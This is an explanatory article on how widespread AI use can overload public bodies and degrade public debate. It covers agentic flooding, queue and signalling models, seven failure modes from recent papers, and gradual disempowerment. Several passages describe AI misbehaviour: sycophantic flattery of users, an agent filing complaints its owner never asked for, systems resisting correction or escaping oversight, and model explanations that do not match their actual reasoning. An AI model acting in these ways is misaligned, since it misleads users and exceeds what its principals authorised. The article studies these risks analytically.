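# Sociopolitical risks from general-purpose AI: how deployment can degrade government capacity and public debate

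## What is meant by sociopolitical risk from AI

Sociopolitical risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are harms to a society's ability to work out what it wants and to act on it through institutions that answer to the public. They come from the combined effect of very many uses of AI, even when each use is harmless or helpful. Suppose a council office has enough staff to read a hundred letters a week, and one week it receives a thousand that residents wrote with the help of a chatbot. Every letter is sincere and factually correct, but the office cannot read nine hundred of them. Whether it lets letters pile up, skims them all, stops after the first hundred, or has its own chatbot summarise them, some people with something to say will probably go unheard. Nobody has done anything wrong, and checking the letters one at a time would reveal no fault in the software.

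### Basic terms

General-purpose AI means AI systems that can do a wide range of tasks. For example, the same chatbot model can draft a letter, explain a tax form and write a computer program. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists this unusual breadth of use among the reasons the technology's risks are hard to manage. Some of these systems also work as AI agents, which have tools and some autonomy, so an agent could send the letter as well as draft it.

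Alignment means making a model behave as its developers or users intend, or in line with stated values. Researchers use the word in different senses. In an abstract in the International Conference on Machine Learning's *2026 position papers* (2026), Tushita Jha, Rory Švarc and Mateusz Bagiński distinguish three concepts of alignment and warn that work that serves one can set back another. Much of the practical alignment work happens in post-training, after the model has learned from a very large body of text. In this stage, the developer shapes how the model answers, using human ratings, written rules or tasks that a computer can score.

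The number of users matters more here than for most questions about AI. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from 29 September, reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the same figure for ChatGPT on stage, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). If one in ten thousand of them asked the chatbot to write to a public body in a given week, 120,000 letters would go out.

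### The definition

The most detailed account of sociopolitical risk from AI comes from computer scientist Zhijing Jin's group at the University of Toronto. The group's March 2026 working draft, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues), defines sociopolitical risks as risks to "collective self-determination", meaning a society's capacity to form shared judgements about common problems and to act on them through accountable institutions.

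The capacity has a social part and a political part. On the social side, people must be able to form beliefs and preferences, argue over them and change their minds, without anything systematically distorting the process. On the political side, institutions must learn what people want, turn it into decisions and answer for the results. A risk counts as sociopolitical if it damages either part or weakens the connection between them.

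The connection can fail even when both ends work. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the example of a public consultation with identity checks strong enough to stop anyone from posing as a crowd. Officials have long treated a coherent, well-structured letter as a rough sign that its writer knows and cares about the subject. Once everybody uses an AI ghostwriter, the quality of a letter no longer indicates this, and officials can misread the public even though every submission is genuine and admissible. In the case of the thousand letters, an office with enough staff to read them all might still be unable to tell which writers had the most at stake.

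The definition is broad, since direct mail or concentrated newspaper ownership could also damage a society's capacity to govern itself. The causal claim is specific to AI: general-purpose systems make text, argument, persuasion and administrative action much cheaper to produce, at a speed, scale and level of opacity that institutions can't handle. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) describes how the 2026 edition of the safety report groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Most sociopolitical risks would count as systemic under this grouping.

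### Government as a loop

To locate the damage, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues borrow a model from the political scientists Karl Deutsch and David Easton, who in works of 1963 and 1965 described government as a system that takes in signals from society and responds to them. The model has three stages:

- Input: people send demands, preferences and information to institutions, by voting, commenting, suing, protesting, petitioning or simply contacting an office.
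- Processing: institutions combine these inputs, rank them and decide, in legislatures, courts, regulators and casework.
- Feedback: institutions publish rulings, policies and explanations, which people can read, contest and take into account the next time they take part.

On this view, good government requires each of the three stages to work, but it also requires inputs to affect what the institution decides and outputs to be clear enough for people to correct mistakes. The model's users admit that it is a simplification, since most real institutions carry out several of these stages at once.

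For example, a resident learns that a developer wants to build flats beside a primary school. She thinks lorries will make the crossing dangerous, and she asks a chatbot to help her with a planning objection.

AI can affect the input before she writes a word. If she and her neighbours all put the question to similar models, they may get the same three or four grounds for objection, and the point about the crossing, which she knows from walking there, may drop out. Or the chatbot may simply agree with her, so that she never hears the case for the flats. AI may also make the letter itself longer. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) recounts what Deborah Evans, who heads an association representing 5,600 council lawyers in the UK, told the Guardian. She said that complaints to councils used to run to about two pages and that most are now around ten times as long. Planning objections are among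 the subjects. Evans's figures are a practitioner's estimate rather than a count, but they suggest that councils have more to read than the number of letters alone would indicate.

At the council, a planning officer has to read the objection, weigh it against the rules and the other letters, and advise whoever takes the decision. Time spent on reading is time not spent on the site. Officials in Riga describe exactly this: in the Latvian outlet Jauns.lv's *Rīgas dome ceļ trauksmi par pārslodzi, ko rada mākslīgā intelekta draudi*, the chair of the city's development committee, Edgars Bergholcs, complains that building inspectors and lawyers are reading very long submissions instead of inspecting buildings. One person sent more than a hundred in about a year, and Latvian law generally requires a substantive reply within ten working days. (The city infers the use of AI from the content of the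 letters, so nobody knows how many people wrote theirs unaided.)

The officer may also use AI. Some UK councils already use it to summarise information and draft documents, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*. A summary that reduces forty objections to "concerns about traffic" leaves out the school crossing, and the officer would notice only by going back to the letters. The model's supplier also sets the rules for which topics it will discuss and how it frames them, though the council may be able to adjust some of these rules. If the supplier cuts off the service, a council that has reorganised its work around it may struggle to do that work.

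Finally, the council publishes its decision and its reasons. The resident can take these up with her councillor, look into a legal challenge, or remember them at the next election. Each of these options depends on the published reasons being the real ones. If a model wrote both the assessment and the explanation, nobody can be sure that they match, because a model's account of its reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer. Meanwhile, somebody may post a convincing fake picture of a much taller building, and the council's correction will take longer to prepare than the picture did. If the resident concludes that the council ignored her because her letter was too short, she will write a longer one next time, and the council will have more to read.

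### The seven failure modes

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort such breakdowns into seven failure modes. In the names of these modes, "epistemic" means related to knowledge and "normative" means related to values.

- Belief homogenisation: many people draft and think with a few similar models, and the range of arguments in public narrows.
- Belief reinforcement: assistants that remember their users and aim to please them make existing views harder to revise.
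- Congested bureaucracy: cheap submissions outrun the staff time available to read and decide them.
- Epistemic flood: people can produce plausible political content faster than anyone can check it and spread a correction.
- Unauditable authority: neither the public nor its watchdogs can reconstruct how an AI-assisted decision came about.
- Normative centralisation: governments that buy AI take on value judgements that a few developers built into it.
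- Power concentration: as AI replaces people's work and cooperation, institutions need citizens less and the owners of AI more.

Power concentration fits the loop less neatly than the other six because it concerns governments' motive to listen, while the others concern whether signals get through and whether people can check what comes back. Governments listen partly because they need people to pay taxes, work and serve in armies. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare a state that did not need people for these things to one funded by oil revenue, where accountability tends to be weaker. A council could receive every objection and still have little reason to care about them.

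### From preprint to conference paper

*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), a preprint dated 23 February, gave an earlier, shorter list of six failure modes that did not include power concentration. It had 14 named authors. The draft of 25 March has 28, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang. According to a note on its first page of references, authors other than the corresponding author do not necessarily endorse every claim.

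The argument also changed between February and March. In February, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues assumed well-aligned models throughout and held that sociopolitical risks would persist even if researchers solved alignment. A month later, they still treated congestion, for instance, as independent of alignment, since a perfectly behaved model makes letters just as easy to produce. But they now traced homogenisation and reinforcement partly to alignment methods, because post-training that rewards safe and pleasing answers can also narrow what a model expresses and encourage it to agree with its user. Their main illustration changed from one citizen who generates thousands of comments to a consultation full of honest comments ghostwritten by AI. The later argument is stronger because it does not depend on anyone misusing AI, and it leaves open that better training could help with some of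 the harms.

The ICML 2026 version, *Position*, takes its main title, *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, from the February preprint. Its subtitle is now *The Case for Sociopolitical Risk*. The abstract also follows February's wording closely and doesn't say how many failure modes there are, probably because ICML's deadline for full papers was 28 January, before either draft was public. The March text therefore looks more like a parallel expansion than a step towards the conference version. The two still differ in substance, because the ICML abstract describes risks that arise while AI "augments rather than replaces human activity", whereas the power concentration in the March draft depends on AI replacing much, if not all, of that activity.

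### An argument with examples

This work belongs to ICML's track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new method or result. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues hold that all seven failure modes are already visible to varying degrees. They cite incidents and other people's experiments, most of which concern individual users or models. They have not measured a decline in any institution's capacity to govern. They list, as a question for future simulations, how many AI-written comments a consultation can receive before it stops yielding useful information.

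Some of the incidents fit the definition poorly. The draft opens with robocalls of January 2024 in which a synthetic imitation of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to "save their vote" for November. The calls reached an estimated 25,000 people. They show that deceiving voters has become cheap while tracing the deception remains slow, but they were a deliberate fraud, and each call was wrongful in itself. After the 2020 election, activists overloaded election offices such as that of Maricopa County, Arizona, with records requests, and they did it without AI. This is good evidence that public offices are fragile, but it shows little about what chatbots add. The overloaded councils in Britain and Latvia fit the definition better, though so far the evidence is mostly testimony from the people who have to do the reading.

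The risk has to be judged against institutions that were already "imperfect and unequal" before AI, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues put it. Channels for public participation have long favoured organised groups with money. A developer could always pay a consultant to write a good letter, while a resident who wrote badly or had no time often sent nothing. Some of the thousand letters at the council office may come from people it had never heard from before, which is a gain for them even as it overwhelms the staff. The March draft therefore claims that AI can make old inequalities worse, and accepts that the same fall in costs might also make new and better institutions possible.

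Others expect societies to adapt without much planning, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that institutions may now have years to adapt where they once had decades, and that the sociopolitical harms of AI reduce the capacity to adapt. The point about speed is plausible, but the one about capacity assumes much of what they set out to show. Some adaptation is already under way. TechRadar reports that public bodies and companies in Britain, faced with the backlog, are considering word limits and template forms for complaints.

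## How these risks differ from harmful outputs and from loss of control

A word limit on complaints may help a council with its backlog, but it would do nothing about a chatbot that insults its users or an AI agent that its owner cannot switch off. Most AI safety research concerns problems like these last two. The insult is a model-level harm, meaning that the fault lies in a single output or in one model's behaviour. The agent points towards loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

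| | Model-level harm | Sociopolitical risk | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One output, or one model's behaviour | An institution or a public, and everyone who uses AI to deal with it | An AI system and the people who oversee it |
| Cause | Poor training, or a user who gets round the safeguards | Many uses that add up, most of them harmless alone | A system that pursues aims nobody gave it and resists correction |
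| Capability needed | Low | That of an ordinary chatbot, for most failure modes | High: the system has to plan, act alone and escape oversight |
| Who is responsible | The developer, sometimes the user | Often nobody in particular | The developer and whoever runs the system |
| What would fix it | Better training and filters | Changes to institutions, sometimes with better training | Alignment, monitoring and a reliable way to shut systems down |

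In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control. Their evidence was published before December 2025, and AI agents have become much more capable since. Most sociopolitical risks do not require systems capable of causing a loss of control, because a chatbot that can write a decent letter is enough to fill a government office's inbox.

### Four cases

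Suppose a council is consulting residents about a new bypass.

If a chatbot drafts one resident's comment for a council consultation and includes a racial slur, that is a model-level harm. The developer can train the model not to write slurs, and the council can delete the comment and continue the consultation as before.

A lobbying firm uses AI to send a council 20,000 emails opposing a bypass, in the names of residents who know nothing about it. This is deliberate misuse, and each email is wrongful in itself. It is also a sociopolitical harm, because the council has to deal with the volume and may conclude that residents oppose a bypass they actually want. Identity checks and prosecution would help more than better-behaved models, which would help only a little because a request for a polite email against a bypass looks the same whoever's name is on it.

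Suppose 20,000 residents each ask a chatbot to help them write an email telling the council what they really think. This is only a sociopolitical risk, because every email would pass an identity check, and there is nobody to prosecute and no output to correct. The council can hire more people to read the emails or change how it asks for opinions.

In the last case, a resident sets up an agent to monitor local planning, and it starts to file complaints she never asked for. This begins as a model-level harm because the fault lies in one model's behaviour, and better alignment would fix it. If she notices and turns the agent off, the harm ends. It would become loss of control only if she, the developer and the council were all unable to stop the agent. If thousands of agents have the same fault, the council also has a sociopolitical problem, even though each owner could turn off their own agent.

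An official may be unable to tell whether emails come from a lobbying firm using stolen names, sincere residents, or AI agents acting outside their users' control. This is one reason real email campaigns are hard to interpret. A wrong guess can lead to the wrong response. Identity checks, for example, would catch the lobbying firm but would only give sincere residents another form to fill in.

### Where the classes overlap

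One event can belong to several of these classes because each has a different criterion. Misuse depends on what someone intended, model-level harm on where the fault lies, loss of control on whether people can still intervene, and sociopolitical risk on what is damaged.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that sociopolitical risks overlap with misuse. In their view, fraud or harassment becomes sociopolitical when it is large or coordinated enough to degrade an institution. Including such cases makes the category larger, but they are not the best evidence for it. If every flood of emails were fraudulent, existing law and better identity checks might be enough, and there would be less need for a new category.

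Sociopolitical harm may also make loss of control more likely, though nobody knows by how much. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that polarisation and distrust make it harder to pass laws on pressing problems, including threats to human survival. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues apply this to AI regulation, arguing that a society whose regulators cannot function will struggle to hold developers to safety rules, or even to decide what "safe" should mean.

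### Harm without a culprit

A technology can do damage even when everyone uses it properly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse because both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as the car that crashed or the person who made the fake video. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives. Their example is the railways of 1914. On one view of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped the war to break out and spread even though the trains ran as designed. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

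A useful test from the structural perspective is whether the risk would have been much lower if one person had behaved differently. It would have been in the case of the stolen names, because the lobbying firm was responsible for all the emails. But no single resident makes a difference when there are 20,000 sincere emails, and probably no single developer does either, since residents whose chatbot refused to help could open another. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

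Existing pressures also shape how people use AI. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a person it had detected early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. A council that rushes to buy a summarising tool because of its backlog could make a similar mistake.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts harms to whole societies by who is accountable for the AI. It asks in turn whether a unified group created the AI, and whether its creators expected a major impact, expected a substantial risk, intended harm, and were acting for a state. The answers lead to six types, from diffusion of responsibility to weapons in the hands of states. As an example of diffuse responsibility, it gives the "flash crash" of 2010, when many companies' trading algorithms interacted and wiped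 more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People later reversed the damage.

The sincere emails fit this type if residents used chatbots from many companies. If nearly everyone used the same chatbot, the classification would depend on what its developer expected. The harm would be "worse than expected" if the developer had not foreseen the overload, and "willful indifference" if it had foreseen the overload and carried on. Published warnings can therefore change who is to blame even when the emails are the same.

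Critch and Russell also suggest that AI systems could avoid harms that come from numbers by taking account of how many copies are running. They call this property scope sensitivity. A bot that persuades one person to spend her lunch break in Central Park gives her a relaxing walk, but if a million copies each persuade someone, the park is terribly crowded. A scope-sensitive chatbot might notice that thousands of people were objecting to the same bypass and suggest a joint letter. To do so, it would need information about other people's conversations, and its developer would in effect be deciding how many objections a council ought to receive.

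### Three relations to alignment

In place of the February claim by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues that the risks would survive a solution to the alignment problem, the March draft sets out three relations between the risks and alignment:

- Some risks persist however well a model is aligned. These are congested bureaucracy, epistemic flood and power concentration, which depend on how cheap AI is and how widely people use it.
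- Alignment methods cause other risks: belief homogenisation, belief reinforcement and normative centralisation. Training that makes a model safe and pleasing can also narrow what it writes, make it too agreeable, or carry its developer's values into a government's work.
- Better alignment would reduce unauditable authority, because a model's stated reasons would match its real ones more often. It would not remove the problem, since there would still be too many decisions to review one by one, and trade secrets could still keep inspectors out.

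This grouping is only approximate. A model that refuses to imitate a politician's voice slightly reduces the epistemic flood, a risk that is supposed to persist regardless. The risks that alignment methods cause also have little in common. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user even when that makes its answers less accurate, is arguably a failure of alignment, because developers want honest answers but training rewarded the answers people liked. Normative centralisation happens when alignment succeeds and the model follows its developer's rules exactly, though the government that bought it may have wanted different rules. More research could reduce sycophancy, but it could not settle whose values a ministry should adopt.

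The February version was already inconsistent about sycophancy. It assumed well-aligned models but listed chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs through flattery as a risk, and a model that flatters people against their interests is not well aligned. The March draft avoids this contradiction, but it no longer supports the claim that every sociopolitical risk would remain if alignment were solved.

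Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that better alignment is necessary but would not remove these risks. A model that served society as well as its user might refuse to help flood a consultation, tell people when they were wrong and explain its decisions truthfully. They agree that alignment would help with flattery, audits and the most blatant fakes. But they argue that even a perfectly aligned model makes it easy to overwhelm a consultation, and that alignment does not stop anyone from replacing people with machines. They add that the benefits of alignment depend on working institutions, because somebody has to set the objectives and check that developers meet them.

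Whether this reply is right depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned model does what its user wants, the reply is right, because 20,000 users want their emails sent. If an aligned model acts in everybody's interest, it would by definition avoid the harm, and the optimist would be right. But somebody would then have to decide which residents should hold back for the sake of the rest. If the chatbot's developer decided, the council's queue would be shorter, but normative centralisation would increase.

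### Gradual disempowerment and citizens' leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people might permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, even if every AI system followed its instructions. In its account, economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, both kinds of influence weaken. Competition punishes any firm or country that holds back from using AI, and the damage spreads, because companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for laws that make them richer. The paper calls the result an existential catastrophe and says that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

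Power concentration, the seventh failure mode, draws on the part of this argument that concerns states. It is modeled on the oil-funded state, which political scientists call a rentier state. Citizens have less bargaining power under such a government because it does not have to tax them, and it can use the oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. A democracy might end up in a similar position if AI profits replaced wages as its main source of tax revenue. Sharing out the proceeds would protect living standards, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also make people depend on a state that no longer relied on taxing their wages.

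People who lost influence in one area could often make up for it in another, for example by striking when parliament ignored them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear that AI could weaken citizens' economic, ideological, political and military leverage at once, leaving fewer ways to recover it.

The evidence from oil is disputed. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed a literature of hundreds of studies and found robust evidence that petroleum helps authoritarian governments last. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, looked at changes within countries over time and found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and the undermining of democracy. Other researchers have since reanalyzed this kind of data and found a harmful effect. Even if they are right, a resource that keeps dictators in office need not bring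 down an established democracy such as Norway, which is still democratic after half a century of oil production.

Advanced AI might also weaken governments. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, consider AI that at least matches people at all decision-making tasks. They warn that states could use it to watch and control everyone, and that private groups could use it to make states too weak to govern. Carvalho (2025), in *The political-economic risks of AI*, treats the breakdown of democratic institutions through human-level AI as a tail risk, an unlikely but very serious outcome.

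Power concentration fits the wording of the definition of sociopolitical risk, since a government that stops needing its citizens' consent is likely to become less accountable. But it stretches the idea, because loss of leverage requires AI to replace much of what people do, whereas congestion requires only that AI help them write. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that none of their seven mechanisms depends on full automation, and partial replacement could reduce people's leverage somewhat. However, they also place power concentration within the logic of gradual disempowerment, and describe their contribution as identifying the institutional mechanisms through which that process occurs. Power concentration is therefore best understood as the early stage of gradual disempowerment.

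AI may move gradually from helping people to replacing them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably have to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous AI. If such teams do better than people working alone, but their work reflects human values less well, humans could start to lose influence while they still hold the jobs.

A separate name for gradual disempowerment is still useful because most sociopolitical harm is reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. A council with a two-year backlog is failing its residents, but they can still elect a new council that hires more staff.

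Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would be as passive as gradual scenarios suggest. Jedlička objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail, but they give little attention to what it would look like or how it might change the outcome. Resistance may also carry risks of its own. Jedlička suggests that some of the most serious disruption may come from how societies react to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself.

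### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Many of these harms are called systemic risks, a term with at least two meanings. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. They discuss the labour market and human autonomy under that heading. They don't give overloaded public bodies a separate section, partly because the 2026 edition of their report concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

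In the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and must affect the EU's market or society on a large scale. The Act's recitals mention both harm to democratic processes and problems of human control, so loss of control is a systemic risk in EU law, whereas the safety report classes it as a malfunction. Twenty thousand sincere emails fit the report's meaning of systemic risk fairly well but the Act's badly, because a small, old model without high-impact capabilities can draft them. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (2025) observes that EU rules address risks linked to platforms, search engines and models, and separately lists the ways AI can undermine democratic institutions.

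### What benchmarks miss and simulations might find

A benchmark scores a model's answers to a set of prompts. All 20,000 sincere emails could get full marks. The harm depends on how many people will use the model and how many staff the council has, and the score measures neither. An office that can read 100 emails a week keeps up if it gets 90 but falls further behind every week if it gets 110, even though the model that drafted them scores the same in both cases.

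This problem differs from what Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap, where tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Even a perfect forecast of a model's answers would not show how they affect the institution that receives them. Critch and Russell tell a fictional story about a similar oversight, in which the testers of an advice chatbot recruit no groups of friends. The people who try it for six months say that it helps them a lot. After its release, it gives the same advice to whole groups of friends, who encourage one another to leave their jobs or drop out of college, and unemployment rises.

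Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want researchers to simulate institutions under load, with language models playing the people involved. They want to know, for instance, how opinion in a simulated public changes when most of its members consult the same model, and whether a false belief becomes harder to correct the longer a chatbot has flattered the person who holds it.

Simulations of this sort would be good for comparing procedures. Researchers could send the same 20,000 emails to a council with a word limit, one that relies on AI summaries and one that asks a randomly chosen panel of citizens, and see which councils lose the point about the school crossing. They could also estimate the volume at which each procedure breaks down, given assumptions about staff and reading speed, and they would not need language models to simulate a simple backlog.

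A council could not use a simulation to predict how many residents will write. A simulation would also be a poor guide to the variety of public opinion. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that simulated people inherit the biases of the models behind them. If one model simulates every citizen, a narrow range of views may be a product of the simulation. Political reactions are even harder to simulate, because a protest movement, or a council that loses patience and closes the consultation, will appear only if the researchers have allowed for it.

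Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want researchers to check simulations against real cases. They also want organisations to monitor the systems they use and share reports of incidents and near misses. A council could start by recording how many pages it receives each week, how long staff take to read them, and how often something a resident wrote changes a decision.

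## Why cheap submissions overload an agency

The number of pages a council receives depends partly on how hard it is to write to one. A planning objection used to take an evening to write, so most residents didn't send one. Friction is the time, money, knowledge and effort that a submission requires. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe it as an implicit filter that kept comments, appeals and records requests within what human staff could read. This filter was mostly unplanned. Agencies hired enough people to handle the letters they were getting, which were few because writing them took effort.

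Economists had an argument for such filters long before chatbots. Van Zandt (2004) pointed out in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* that as messages become easier to send, the bottleneck becomes the recipients' attention. Making messages harder to send shifts the screening to the senders, who already know what their messages contain. A resident who walks past the school crossing every day knows whether she has something to add about it, while the planning officer has to read her letter to find out. If the letter takes her an hour to write, she will probably write it only if she has something to add.

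In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, recalls asking an AI agent whether the council tax band on a house was fair. (The band is the value bracket that decides how much local tax a British household pays.) The agent replied that the band was higher than all the neighbours' and offered to go further. Loosemore stopped it there, but he believes it would have compared floor areas and sale prices, written an appeal and submitted it, for one click and about 12p.

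### The three administrative burdens

AI reduces some kinds of friction more than others. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides the costs people face in dealing with government into learning, compliance and psychological costs. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) matches each kind to things AI agents can do.

| Burden | What it costs the applicant | What AI can do |
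|---|---|---|
| Learning | Finding out that a service exists, who qualifies and how to apply | Explain the rules in plain language, check a person's details against them, watch for new entitlements |
| Compliance | Filling in forms, collecting documents, meeting deadlines | Draft the text, work through the website, find and attach papers, reply on time |
| Psychological | Stigma, stress and loss of control | Remember the case so that nobody has to explain it again, chase progress, deal with rejections |

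Some of this has not happened yet. In the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected, people mostly had a chatbot write the text and did everything else by hand. Stigma may be the hardest burden to remove, since a chatbot can't keep other people from seeing someone pay with food stamps. Moynihan and colleagues cite a survey of Americans who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them, in which 27% said they would not apply. Many disliked depending on what they saw as handouts, or did not want to be seen paying with stamps.

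Even without a chatbot, making a benefit or service slightly easier to request can still greatly increase demand. Surveys found that 43% of people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American tax credit for low-paid workers, had never heard of it. Reminders from the tax authority raised take-up by 41% among people who had not claimed at first. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by a third.

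### When it pays to file

A simple rule links cost to demand. A person files if the chance of success multiplied by the benefit is greater than the cost of filing:

chance × benefit > cost

Suppose someone has a 10% chance of winning a £200 refund, so her claim is worth £20 on average. She won't file if the forms take an afternoon that she values at £50, but she will if an AI agent does the work for 12p.

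The rule also gives the weakest claim worth making. If a claim costs £50 to make, a £200 refund is worth pursuing only with at least a 25% chance of getting it. At 12p, the threshold drops to 0.06%, so almost any claim is worth a try. But the lower cost also brings in people with excellent claims who found the process unusually hard. Someone with a 90% chance of getting the same refund would still have stayed away if poor eyesight or a sick parent made the paperwork as much of a burden to her as losing £250.

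AI can also raise the other side of the inequality, because a better-drafted claim may be more likely to succeed and an agent that reads all the rules may find a larger entitlement. Companies also have a reason to file. Claims management firms have long submitted templated claims, for instance over delayed flights, in return for a share of the money. A firm that took a quarter of our £200 refund could expect £5 per claim at a 10% chance of success. That would barely cover a clerk's time, but it is well above 12p.

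People do not calculate like this. Moynihan and colleagues warn that burdens which look minor to an administrator can have dramatic effects on the people who face them, because people put off unpleasant tasks, misjudge their chances and prefer to leave things as they are. Schmitz and colleagues accept this about individuals but argue that the rule often describes a whole population well. The rule is a fairly safe guide to the direction of change but a poor guide to its size, partly because the 12p figure leaves out the worry of opening the reply.

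### More requests and longer requests

In agentic flooding, as Schmitz and colleagues define it, AI agents cause a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service, and the surge substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, since most can now search the web, and courts, consultations and records requests as services. A tax office whose computers process twice as many returns without difficulty does not meet the definition, because the surge causes no strain.

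Flooding can be quantitative, with more requests, or qualitative, with longer or more complex ones. A chatbot can prompt new requests by telling people about a benefit they had never heard of, or add work to a request the office would have received anyway by turning a two-page complaint into twenty pages. The two kinds often occur together, and most of the 84 suspected cases that Schmitz and colleagues gathered involved longer or more complex requests. Limiting each person to one request does not stop those requests from getting longer.

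A submission can also take more work to answer than its length suggests. *When AI floods government services* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a case in the Netherlands in which a municipality and a court spent a great deal of time refuting arguments that relied on non-existent sources, probably invented by ChatGPT. A false citation takes a second to produce, but someone has to search for the source before concluding that it doesn't exist.

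### A queue with one official

The simplest model of a queue shows why a modest surge can cause a long wait. One official handles cases one at a time, in the order they arrive. Cases arrive at random, and some take longer than others. If the official can finish 100 a week on average, the mean time from a case's arrival to its decision, in weeks, is:

mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Arrivals a week | Capacity a week | Mean time to a decision | Average number of cases in the office |
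|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.05 weeks (a quarter of a working day) | 4 |
| 95 | 100 | 0.2 weeks (one working day) | 19 |
| 110 | 100 | Keeps growing | Rises by about 10 a week |
| 80, each taking 20% longer | 83.3 | 0.3 weeks (a day and a half) | 24 |

Going from 80 cases a week to 95 is an increase of 19%, but the mean time quadruples because the official has less spare time to catch up after a busy spell. Her free time falls from a fifth of the week to a twentieth, so a busy Monday can still be causing delays the following week. With 110 cases a week, she never catches up. After a year, about 520 people are waiting, and a new arrival can expect to wait more than five weeks.

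Longer letters do similar damage even if the number of letters stays the same. If each case takes 20% more time, capacity falls from 100 cases a week to 83, and the same 80 people a week wait six times as long. If each case took twice as long, capacity would fall to 50 and the backlog would grow by 30 cases a week. Deborah Evans estimates that complaints to British councils have become about ten times as long. Reading them surely does not take ten times as long, but a much smaller increase would be enough to overload an agency like this one.

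Many services already run close to capacity. Schmitz and colleagues attribute this to tight budgets, inefficient procedures and legal duties to keep overheads low. A small surge in submissions does the most harm to an office with no idle staff, even though such an office looks well run.

The model leaves out much of how a real office works. An office has several officials, who can work late, take urgent cases first or answer similar letters together. Letters also come in bunches, before a deadline or after a campaign, which makes delays worse than the formula suggests. The formula gives a long-run average, and an office near capacity takes a while to reach it, so a brief surge may end before delays get that long. The model also leaves out people who give up waiting, and those who add to the backlog by writing again to ask what has happened. Most seriously, it doesn't account for an official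 who keeps up by skimming, which would keep waiting times short but make her decisions worse.

### Effort as a signal

Even an office that could read everything would lose the information that the effort behind a letter used to carry.

In *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review* (2006), the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson made an argument of this kind about American judges, who often have to review regulations on subjects they know little about. Judges commonly look at how well the agency has explained itself, and Stephenson argued that this can be useful even to a judge who can't follow the science. A long, detailed and polished explanation costs money to produce, so an agency that pays for one probably thinks the regulation is worth a lot. If the agency and the court want broadly similar things, the judge can treat that as evidence in the regulation's favour.

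Much the same logic applies when citizens write to officials. Suppose keeping a school crossing safe is worth £100 to one resident and £5 to another, and a careful letter takes £30 worth of effort. Only the first resident writes, so the planning officer can infer that she cares quite a lot. Once a careful letter costs 12p, both residents send one. Both are sincere and their letters may be equally good, so the officer can tell from the quality only that each values the safe crossing at more than 12p.

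Effort can also indicate knowledge. Someone who uses the crossing daily can describe it in ten minutes, while someone who has never seen it would have to go and look. As long as people who know the subject can write a detailed letter with less effort, detail is a sign of knowledge. The economist Michael Spence developed this idea for job markets in 1973, and the best recent evidence on how AI affects such signals also comes from hiring.

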